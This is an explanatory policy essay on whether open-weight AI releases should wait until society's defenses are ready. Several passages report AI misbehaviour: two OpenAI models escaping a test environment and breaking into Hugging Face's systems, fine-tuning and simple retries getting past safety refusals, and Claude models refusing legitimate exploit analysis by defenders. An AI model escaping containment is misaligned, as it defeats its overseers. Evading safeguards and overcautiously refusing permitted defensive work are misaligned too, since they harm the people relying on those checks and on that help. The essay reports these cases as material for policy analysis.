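# Readiness conditions and the risk of indefinitely delayed open-weight AI releases

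## What a readiness condition for open release is

A readiness condition is a rule that a developer may publish the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the numbers that make it work, only once society's defenses can cope with what the model makes possible. For example, software companies might first have to fix the flaws that the model could find, or sellers of synthetic DNA might have to start screening the orders that it could help someone design. Some developers and researchers regard this as ordinary caution about an irreversible step. Critics answer that defenses are never complete, so such a condition can delay any release indefinitely.

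### Why nobody can undo the publication of weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then hold nearly everything the model gained from training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Developers who sell access to a model usually keep the file to themselves. Users send requests through an app, or from their own programs through an interface called an API, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer watch for abuse, filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Some companies also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples without receiving the file. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes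 the file itself but usually not the training data or training code, so "open weights" means less than "open source" does for ordinary software.

Open release has real benefits, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework together. Researchers can study a model's internals, which an API hides. Organizations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, speakers of less common languages can adapt it, and security teams can build it into their defenses without depending on a handful of suppliers.

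The developer pays for all this in control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can neither rescind published weights nor monitor what people do with them. A website can delete its copy, but the copies on private drives remain. The developer also loses the chance to improve safeguards as people discover holes in them, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

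Some safeguards are part of the released file, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training reverses this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, gathers the experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Zhan and colleagues also removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but the developer of a hosted model can still shut the attacker's account. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to train the model at all. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks set by AISI, but the testers got past the refusals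 by trying again a few times.

A model's size gives some protection, since running and retraining the largest models takes skill and expensive hardware. But Tse and colleagues observe that one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. One of the strongest defenses they identify is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards exposes less. Even then, a user can give the finished model the missing information.

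The two mistakes are therefore unequal, because a developer can't undo a release that came too early but can still publish a model it has held back too long. Waiting does lose whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

### From the model to the society around it

Most methods of managing AI risk act on the model or on access to it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that these methods will become less effective as more people become able to build models of a given strength. The computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By one estimate they cite, 29 organizations have since trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. Restricting a capability forever would eventually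 mean policing very small companies, and perhaps even individuals.

Their complement to restriction is adaptation, which means changing other parts of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy similarly includes both cutting emissions, which reduces warming, and building sea walls, which limits the damage from the warming that still happens.

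Adaptation can reduce harm at different points on the way from a capability to its effects. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into letting an intruder in, a technique known as spear phishing. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance when the company hides its staff's contact details or the state credibly threatens punishment. Defense keeps the emails that arrive from working, through staff training and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the harm once the intruder is in. For example, if the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the stolen files are worth less to a buyer.

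Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle for choosing among measures of avoidance, defense and remedy. Society assesses the risks, assesses the possible responses, then implements the responses and measures whether they work. Resilience, as Bernardi and colleagues use the term, is the capacity to keep running this cycle, which has no last step because the measurements feed a new assessment of risk. Anyone who wants to turn resilience into a test for release must therefore choose a stopping point, and the 2024 paper doesn't offer one. Reaching a stopping point may also take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between the general recognition that smoking kills and the measures against it.

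Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which widens access in steps, because it gives society more time to adapt. But they present adaptation mainly as a way to have more openness, because without it the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict them. A readiness condition, which they did not propose, would require society to adapt before a model is published.

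By 2026 the requirement had entered guidance for developers. Tse and colleagues, who cite the 2024 paper, base their release threshold on four elements. Three determine the exposure that a release creates: the settings in which people will use the model, the actors who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. The fourth, societal resilience, determines how much exposure a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience, so a model can be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next, even if its weights haven't changed. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines likewise asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready as well as whether the model is safe.

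### Capability, marginal risk and readiness

Arguments about open release often run together three tests that can give different answers.

A capability test blocks the open release of any model whose capabilities pass a set threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Because safeguards are so easy to remove, testers have to measure what a skilled attacker could extract from the weights after retraining. The model's good behavior at release is weak evidence of that. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, also divides open models by capability in *Our position on open-weights models*, calling those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released as open weights, even with safeguards.

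A marginal-risk test measures how much risk a release would add. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in societal risk from misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if people can find the same information through a web search. In their method, the analyst names a threat, establishes the existing risk and defenses, looks for evidence of additional risk, assesses how easily new defenses could meet it, and states the assumptions. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They acknowledge that the method is limited as a rule for release because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model. A series of releases that each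 add a small, acceptable risk can also add up to a large one.

A readiness test checks whether defenses are good enough for the danger people would face after release. It overlaps with marginal risk, because Kapoor and colleagues also consider defenses, but readiness measures a level rather than a change.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls small water systems. A rival published an equally skilled model last month, and most water utilities have not repaired the flaws. The developer's model fails a capability test that forbids this skill. Its release passes a marginal-risk test, because an attacker gains almost nothing from a second such model, but it fails a readiness test, because the utilities remain exposed.

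In a variation of this case, no rival has published anything, most utilities have installed the repairs, and the rest can run their pumps by hand. The release would add some risk because attackers would gain a tool they lacked. A strict marginal-risk test would therefore block it, but a readiness test might allow it because the utilities can withstand the attacks that would follow.

A developer also has less control over whether a readiness condition is met than over whether its model passes a capability test. It can pass a capability test by training a model with fewer dangerous skills. Readiness depends largely on work the developer cannot do itself, such as repairing thousands of water systems owned by others. That work falls to utilities, software vendors and governments, many of which have no particular interest in whether the model is released.

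### What the condition has to specify

Before anyone can apply "release when society is ready" as a rule, someone has to specify which model it covers, which threats count, whose defenses matter, what level those defenses must reach, who decides, and what happens if the defenses fall short. The table lists these details for the invented water-system model alongside the answers that Tse and colleagues give.

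| Part | The invented water-system model | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | This model only | Open-weight models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier, the most capable models in existence |
| Which threats | Remote attacks on pumps and water treatment | Red lines for cyber offense, biological and chemical threats, mass persuasion and loss of control |
| Whose defenses | Utilities above a stated size in named countries | The "receiving society" |
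| What level | Nine in ten have installed the repairs | A holistic judgment across the four elements |
| Who decides | A named panel outside the company | Chiefly the developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |
| What happens if the level is not reached | The panel must renew the hold by a set date, or the weights go public | Suspension "pending re-evaluation", with no date |

A broader answer can make sense. Tse and colleagues wrote about many kinds of danger for many developers, most of whom would have no use for a count of repaired pumps. But each broad answer leaves something to argue about later. Unlike a rule about one named model, a rule about frontier models covers a different set of models every few months. The "receiving society" is hard to identify when anyone in any country can download the file, and a release that waits for the least prepared country may wait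 much longer than one that waits for the developer's own. Outsiders can check whether nine in ten utilities have installed a repair, but they can't check a holistic judgment in the same way.

The last part matters most for the length of a delay, because it determines what happens when nobody acts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and to act as capabilities grew. Under that advice, publication continues by default, whereas a readiness condition delays it until someone makes a case for release.

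If the condition also includes a date, or a person who must renew the hold and give reasons, someone has to decide to keep waiting. Without either, the weights can stay private without anyone refusing to publish them, because the utilities are slow, the panel never meets, or new threats join the list just as defenders deal with the old ones. The condition then becomes an indefinite veto, meaning that in practice it blocks release without end. This can happen without bad faith, although a company that earns money from hosted access may have little reason to hurry.

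Other developers continue to improve their models in the meantime. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Some writers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. This period can end while a particular model is still waiting for approval.

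Some people see a readiness condition as effectively a veto, because readiness is never complete and those who judge it can always ask for more. Others think release should wait as long as readiness takes, because nobody can recall the weights if the judgment proves wrong. A third group accepts delay only with a deadline and with release criteria that the parties fix in advance.

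## The case that a readiness condition becomes a permanent veto

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the critics' case most fully. It starts from two decisions by American companies. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, partly because the model was weaker than the best closed ones, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. Meta, which had long championed open models, had delayed its largest, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models to itself because of "novel safety concerns". From these decisions the commentary infers an unspoken rule that companies may openly release only models that are behind the frontier.

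The rule rests on uncertainty, and every new frontier model has unfamiliar risks, so someone can always doubt that it is safe to publish. Legal precautions also burden open releases more than hosted ones. A company that hosts its model decides who uses it, so it can obey export controls, licensing rules and vague liability standards. A company that publishes the weights has given up that control and may have no clear way to comply.

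An AI Frontiers commentary argues that if open models always stay behind, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a handful of firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". Customers would lose the freedom to inspect and adapt the best models. Many developers use that freedom where they have it. By the time of the commentary, they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open models.

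A year later much of the industry took up the cause in a letter to US policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter is dated July 24 and had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many independent teams will find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. They also warn that if the world depends on a few closed models, the failure of one would hurt everyone. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions".

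Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter therefore mainly responds to a ban, which is a blunter measure than a readiness condition. "Premature" also has the same weakness critics find in "not ready", since the signatories don't explain how anyone would know when restriction was no longer premature.

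Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 10, 2026) also raises a concern about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Rules that penalize open weights would favor closed models, and a market with a few closed suppliers would give those suppliers more influence over later rules.

The article also gives a good example of caution hurting defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company best known for its site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. The company made progress only with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer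 Z.ai. The incident is evidence that hosted models can fail people in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence for publishing a stronger model, because GLM-5.2 was already public and a hosted model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders might have worked as well.

### What the signatories sell

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that models run on, so demand for its products grows as people run more models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the letter as an attempt to "commoditize" a complement, which is a product that people use together with the one a company sells. If models become cheap, people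 can spend more on the chips, computing and software that go with them. Mowshowitz also quotes a skeptic who implied that Microsoft was being inconsistent, because it has not released the source code for Windows.

Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed over the following days. Mowshowitz thinks they did so because they had nothing to lose by signing. Anthropic did not sign. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and plentiful open models could squeeze their profit margins. Amodei complained in Anthropic's reply that people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, concludes that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate.

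It is hard to find an impartial judge of readiness because many of the organizations that know enough to judge it would gain or lose from the decision. Those interests don't make either side's argument wrong.

### Who makes the veto argument

None of these three sources contains the full veto argument. The AI Frontiers commentary comes closest when it criticizes a persistent gap between open and closed models, but it argues against precaution in general and never discusses a rule that release should wait for society's defenses. The letter and the Brookings article only imply that restrictions, once in place, would last.

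People have made this argument more openly in narrower disputes. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set federal safety rules for leading AI developers. The first analysis Mowshowitz saw conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but still rejected it because "the regulator could move the thresholds".

A standard that every capable model fails is a veto, even if it was not intended as one. Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own hosted models. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of them, and the company switched both off worldwide. Anthropic objected that other companies' models also had the capability that prompted the order, and that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", as The Next Web recalled when the company declined to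 sign the July letter.

These complaints combine into an argument with four premises:

1. Society's defenses always have gaps.
2. Whoever applies the condition can reword what counts as ready.
3. The decider gets the blame for harm after a release but hardly any for the good that a withheld model would have done.
4. Models keep getting more capable, so defenses that would have been good enough last year no longer are.

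If the argument is right, whoever decides on releases will always have a gap in readiness to cite and a reason to cite it, so no model will ever be approved. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

### Defenses always have gaps

If readiness meant having no gaps in defense, nobody would ever be ready. Thinking Machines, whose approach to release is the nearest thing to a developer's actual readiness condition, describes readiness as many layers of defense. It names two: organizations that repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and research that produces better defensive tools. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledged that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from open-weight models.

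But a condition can allow for some gaps, for example by requiring that nine in ten water utilities have repaired a flaw. AI Frontiers itself lists defenses that don't depend on the model's developer: banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix vulnerable software, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic DNA can control who buys from them. If these count, society may be partly ready before anyone starts preparing for a particular model. Gaps produce a veto only when the condition requires society to be "ready" without specifying how ready, because whoever decides can then treat any remaining gap as a reason to wait.

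### Whose readiness counts

The gaps are much larger if the condition covers every country where people could download the model. Adapting to advanced AI takes engineers who can protect and restore power grids and hospitals, health systems that can handle an outbreak, and officials who know which AI systems people are using and whom to call at the companies that built them. Many developing countries lack several of these and are unlikely to acquire them by 2030. Experienced staff and trust in institutions are especially hard to build quickly. A power outage caused by a cyberattack will also last longer in a country with few electrical engineers, and a new government in an unstable country may be unable to counter an insurgent group that floods the country with false stories in dozens of local languages.

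This is a serious argument against releasing a model just because rich countries can cope with it. It also supports the critics' case, because it means a worldwide standard would remain unmet into the 2030s, when models will be far stronger.

The forecast is uncertain, and "developing countries" covers places as different as India and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some defenses spread quickly once someone has developed them, as airport security procedures did after September 11, 2001. Countries can buy other defenses, though they may then depend on a foreign supplier. In some places, the local danger may be small at first because so few people have the skills to misuse a model. But health systems and supply chains are slow to build everywhere.

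Leaving the least prepared countries out of the standard makes the condition easier to meet, but it exposes their people to a risk that nobody counted. Including those countries keeps a model from people who might have run it cheaply and adapted it to their own languages. A narrower rule might list particular protections in particular countries and require someone to pay for them before release. That could be very expensive, but the condition would at least have a definite end point.

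### The standard can be reworded

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage of access to the next, what should stop that progress, or how to measure the readiness of the world outside the company. Because it hasn't set a standard for readiness, nobody could accuse it of moving one. It promises a more detailed framework and warns that the stages do not automatically end in publication.

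Thinking Machines has not used that freedom to block its first models, though. It published Inkling and Inkling-Small after its own tests, tests by four outside organizations, and an experiment in which it retrained the models to comply with harmful requests. It approved them mainly because they added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The readiness condition will matter more when the company has a frontier model, because it won't be able to use that justification.

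Mowshowitz replies that critics of the FRONTIER Act are asking for the impossible, because no law can protect the public from catastrophe and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials later decide. Another 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a government determined to ban open models already has other tools, and that a government that doesn't want to ban them won't do so because of this bill.

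That is a good reply to someone who wants open models to be immune from regulation, but a critic who only wants the thresholds to be hard to change can accept all of it without changing their position.

Some rewording is also necessary. NTIA expected testing procedures to change as models did, and officials would learn little about the models of 2026 from a hacking test written for those of 2024. Rewording can also loosen the standard, for instance if new evidence suggests a model is less dangerous than people feared. So the power to reword doesn't by itself produce delay. Whether the standard tends to get stricter depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose.

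### Who gets the blame

The intuition behind the third premise is that the victims of an attack can be identified and have lawyers, while the patients who would have benefited from a tool that nobody built don't know they missed out. This is plausible, but it only partly fits the politics of AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), which is neutral on open weights, argues that the public hates to prepare for disasters and overreacts once they happen, as with the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, an official who restricts open models before anything terrible has happened should expect abuse rather than political safety, and a letter with 235 corporate signatures is some evidence of this. After a disaster, the same official would be in trouble for hesitating. The essay predicts that if an anthrax attack planned with AI killed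 even two people, governments would panic and ban everything.

On this account, the risk of blame encourages release until the first serious incident and restriction afterwards. A readiness condition applied calmly for years would then threaten open models less than a ban passed in a week.

Some of the costs of delay also fall directly on companies. Closed developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts, according to an argument that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 26. But they earn this income by selling access to the model, which they can do while keeping the weights private, and publishing the weights would help competitors catch up sooner. The pressure to launch a product quickly therefore doesn't push companies to publish the weights, and it may discourage them from doing so.

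The blame premise is therefore strongest when the decision-maker sells hosted access or has recently been through an incident, and weak when the decision-maker is a company whose business depends on people using its open models.

### Capabilities keep rising

Whether rising capabilities make the condition impossible to meet depends on which model the condition applies to. To see why, suppose a single scale could measure both how dangerous a model is and how much danger society can absorb. No such scale exists, and the figures below are invented.

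The capability of the most advanced model starts at 100 and rises 14 points a year, so after *t* years it is 100 + 14*t*. The capability society can absorb starts at 80 and rises 8 points a year, so after *t* years it is 80 + 8*t*.

If the condition requires society to be ready for the newest model in existence, it is never met, because society starts 20 points short and falls another 6 points behind each year.

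If the condition concerns today's model, the target stays at 100, and society reaches it in two and a half years, when 80 + 8*t* = 100. A model finished in year 2 has a level of 128, which society reaches in year 6, so its release is delayed by four years. A model finished in year 4 has a level of 156, and its release is delayed by five and a half years. Each additional year before a model is finished adds nine months to the delay.

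The decider can also raise the requirement for a model that hasn't changed. Suppose the requirement for today's model rises by 4 points a year, perhaps because the decider adds a new threat to the list each spring. Society then closes the gap by 4 points a year instead of 8, and the wait doubles to five years. If the requirement rose by 6 points a year, the wait would be ten years, and if it rose by 8, the wait would never end.

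| What society must be ready for | Condition met | Wait | Frontier's lead at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model at any time | Never | Endless | No release |
| Today's model | Year 2.5 | 2.5 years | 35 points |
| A model finished in year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years | 56 points |
| A model finished in year 4 | Year 9.5 | 5.5 years | 77 points |
| Today's model, with the bar rising 4 points a year | Year 5 | 5 years | 70 points |
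| Today's model, with the bar rising 8 points a year | Never | Endless | No release |

The last column matters most for the complaint in the AI Frontiers commentary. When each model has its own fixed target, every model eventually comes out, so none is vetoed, but each comes out further behind the frontier than the one before. People will get open models to study or adapt, but never one that can compete with the best closed models.

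If defenses improved faster, so that society also gained 14 points a year, every model would wait about 17 months and the wait would stop growing. The condition about the newest model would still never be met, because society would remain 20 points short. Defenses would have to improve faster than the frontier for long enough to catch up. Thinking Machines writes that its path to open weights works only if defenses improve as quickly as models do. That pace would keep the waits from growing if each model has its own target, but it would not be enough if the target is always the newest model.

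So far the example has assumed that delay doesn't affect the pace of defense, but it may. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that if a company keeps developing and using stronger models while withholding them from the public, society has less chance to understand the technology and react to it. In SC Media's *The deferral trap*, David Mussington similarly argues that people learn to supervise AI systems by working with them, so an institution that waits until it can adopt AI responsibly may lose the ability to do so. In the example, if the delay cut society's progress from 8 points a year to 4, today's model would wait five years instead of two and a half, even with a fixed bar.

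Neither author was writing specifically about weights, and people can learn a great deal from hosted access. *Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects in the medium term, and probably makes matters worse in the long term. But it doubts that giving a few chosen partners access provides society with most of the benefits of a public launch. If that is right, a developer that shows a model only to selected defenders may be slowing the preparation it is waiting for.

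### When the argument goes through

A readiness condition becomes a permanent veto if it refers to whatever model is newest, unless defenses can overtake the frontier. It also becomes one if the decider raises the bar for a particular model at least as fast as defenses improve, or if the defenses that matter have stopped improving. If the model and the bar are fixed and defenses keep improving, the wait ends. If defenses also keep pace with the frontier, later models aren't delayed any longer than earlier ones.

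Thinking Machines seems to have particular models in mind, since it expects that a model held back today can become less risky as defenses change. Its condition therefore doesn't shift to each new model, but without a measure of readiness, the standard for release can still drift. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only models near the frontier, so on a literal reading, it stops covering a model that is held back long enough. The developer could then release that model because it had become obsolete, even if nobody was any better prepared. AI Frontiers complained about this rule, under which developers can release only models that are behind the frontier.

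The argument does not apply to some conditions, because the developer can satisfy them alone. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations, share the results with government institutes and write down their reasons for release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A required pass mark could still block a release, but the developer would know which test the model had failed.

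### A long wait can still be right

Proving that a condition would cause a very long delay doesn't prove that the delay is a mistake. Anthropic's reply to the industry letter gives the hardest case. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take several years at best, as the American program to develop COVID vaccines did. If a country needs six years to build that defense, a six-year wait reflects the size of the danger and doesn't imply bad faith. Waiting also keeps the option of releasing later.

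The signatories' main answer is that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests before release to settle the question. The result may well differ by field, because software companies can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while each person has to be vaccinated individually.

Mowshowitz goes further, holding that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. For anyone who believes that, an indefinite veto is the correct policy, so it is no objection that a readiness condition amounts to one. But they should defend a permanent restriction openly. People are entitled to know whether they are being asked to accept a delay or a permanent restriction, because they will plan differently if they expect a model in two years than if they know they will never get it.

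### Who has to prove what

Nobody can measure readiness precisely, so the effect of a readiness condition depends heavily on what happens when the evidence is unclear. AI Frontiers proposes permitting powerful open models by default. A government could restrict a model only if its risk were unacceptable and a less burdensome measure would not be enough. Weak evidence would count for less than strong evidence, even when the possible outcome was terrible.

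NTIA had taken a similar position in 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open weights for now rather than restrict them. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs and thresholds in advance and prepare responses, which could include limits on publication. NTIA argued that restricting weights immediately would also have prevented people from gathering the evidence they needed.

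NTIA recognized that, under its own approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. A rule that waits for proof of danger can therefore fail in the same way as a rule that waits for proof of readiness, because the proof may not arrive in time to be useful. NTIA proposed treating closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to reach the same capabilities months or years later, an interval it called the "policymaking runway".

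In cybersecurity, the warning has since come. NTIA found in 2024 that the added risk from open models was unclear, and in 2025 AI Frontiers still wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. NTIA based its advice not to restrict open weights on the evidence of 2024, so nobody can apply it unchanged to a model with those skills. People still disagree about whether giving everyone such a model would help attackers or defenders more.

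The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, puts more of the burden on those who want to publish. CFG's *Beyond the binary* supports openness where society can manage the risks responsibly, but warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. In a separate article on whether open-weight models can ever be safe, CFG proposes that evaluators ask whether a model at a given capability level is safe to release under current conditions and, if not, what further safeguards would make it safe. Under that rule, the developer still has to make the case for release, but an evaluator who refuses has to name the missing safeguards.

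## The case for waiting as long as readiness takes

An evaluator can name the missing safeguards without knowing when anyone will build them. People who favor an open-ended readiness condition see no need to guess the date, because a developer can always publish later. If defenses take two years longer than expected, the public gets the model two years late, but releasing it at a fixed deadline would also give it to the people those defenses were meant to stop.

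The developer's decision also covers more than the model it has tested. Tse and colleagues advise developers to consider the whole range of modified versions that might follow, most of which don't exist yet.

### What a wait can buy

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knew how much people would later value it in its natural state. Claude Henry studied irreversible investments in the same year. They found that someone who weighs only today's expected costs and benefits will take the irreversible step too readily. If better information is on the way, being able to act on it has value, even to a person who doesn't mind risk.

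In an invented example with two periods, an open model yields benefits of 10 in each period after its release. There is a 20% chance that society's defenses are inadequate, in which case the release also causes harm of 100. The developer doesn't know whether the defenses are adequate.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − (20% of 100) | 0 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if defenses are adequate | 80% of 10 | 8 |
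| Wait one period and learn nothing | Releasing would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the model stays private | 0 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing, but the chance of inadequate defenses falls to 5% | 10 − (5% of 100) | 5 |

A developer that waits and learns the truth gives up the first period's 10. In one case out of five, it avoids a release that would have been worth −90 in the second period. That saves 18 on average, for a net gain of 8. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it loses the first period's benefits and has no reason to decide differently in the second. Delay has value here only if it produces information or better defenses.

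The information also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose the developer's tests never raise a false alarm but miss some dangerous cases. If they catch nine in ten, waiting for the results is worth 6.2. If they catch only half, a clean result doesn't justify release, so waiting is again worth 0. In this example, the tests are useful only if they catch more than about 56% of the dangerous cases.

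The same model can be used to argue against deadlines. Suppose there is an even chance that the evidence arrives before the second period. A developer that may keep waiting if the evidence doesn't arrive has a choice worth 4, but the value falls to −1 if the developer must publish in the second period unless someone has found a danger, because half the time it will publish without the evidence. This assumes that the deadline doesn't make anyone gather evidence faster, although supporters of deadlines mainly hope that it will.

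Releasing now can be the better choice if the model stays useful for longer. If it stays useful for six periods instead of two, releasing now and waiting one period to learn the truth are both worth 40. Beyond six periods, releasing now is better, because the benefits add up while the harm happens once. But if the harm is rarer and larger, such as a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, waiting to learn remains better until the model has more than 51 useful periods. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for engineered pandemics than for a modest rise in online fraud.

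The example also favors delay by assuming that a late release is as useful as an early one. If better models have appeared by the second period and releasing this one yields only 4, waiting to learn the truth is worth 3.2, and the option to publish later has lost more than half its value.

### Learning before the weights are public

In Arrow and Fisher's land-use problem, people can learn more about a forest while leaving it alone, but defenders may need to use an AI model to prepare for it. Thinking Machines recognizes this tension in its July 2026 post. Each expansion of access that helps defenders also lets in more people who could misuse the model.

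Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages and, at each one, to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It might start with monitored access through an API, allow hosted fine-tuning, or admit vetted defenders before others. It would then use what it learns at one stage to plan the next. This is a sensible way to gain information while keeping most of the option to wait, since the developer can still withdraw a hosted model. The company adds that the stages have to move quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant, but it doesn't say how quickly.

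CFG has similar ideas for models that are too risky to publish but useful to science. Researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the raw weights. Others could download the weights after proving who they are, much as scientists apply for access to medical records in the UK Biobank. Downloading preserves less of the option to wait, because the theft or deliberate leak of a single vetted researcher's copy would make the release permanent.

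The assessment of Inkling shows the kind of evidence a developer can collect before releasing a model. Thinking Machines tested the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge. The company also tested its responses to direct requests for harmful material and to attempts to misuse it while it operated other software. Other tests paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

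Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines didn't think comparing Inkling with existing models was enough, so it also asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, might make a known danger easier to exploit. But nearly all this work produced information about the model. To find out whether society could cope with a more dangerous one, someone would have to study hospitals, water utilities and sellers of synthetic DNA.

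Thinking Machines is also looking for a way to avoid the wait. If developers could remove a model's dangerous skills and leave its general intelligence intact, they could publish a safer model without waiting for society to prepare for the original. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company asks researchers whether filtering the training data reduces the help a model can give with dangerous tasks, and whether filters can find the dangerous material without throwing out large amounts of harmless science. It describes this as an open research question, so developers can't yet count on filtering as an alternative to delay.

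For now, Thinking Machines decides model by model whether to release openly. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that publishing Inkling doesn't commit the company to opening its later models.

### Who ends the wait, and on what evidence

Staged access gives a developer a way to proceed when the evidence is good, but no standard for how good the evidence must be. Tse and colleagues go further by sorting models into three zones. The developer publishes a model in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains it. In the yellow zone, the developer stages the release or restricts access. For example, it may host the model while deciding whether to release the weights, or have security partners test the model first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, where a model crosses a threshold such as one for biological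 or cyber threats, the developer suspends the release.

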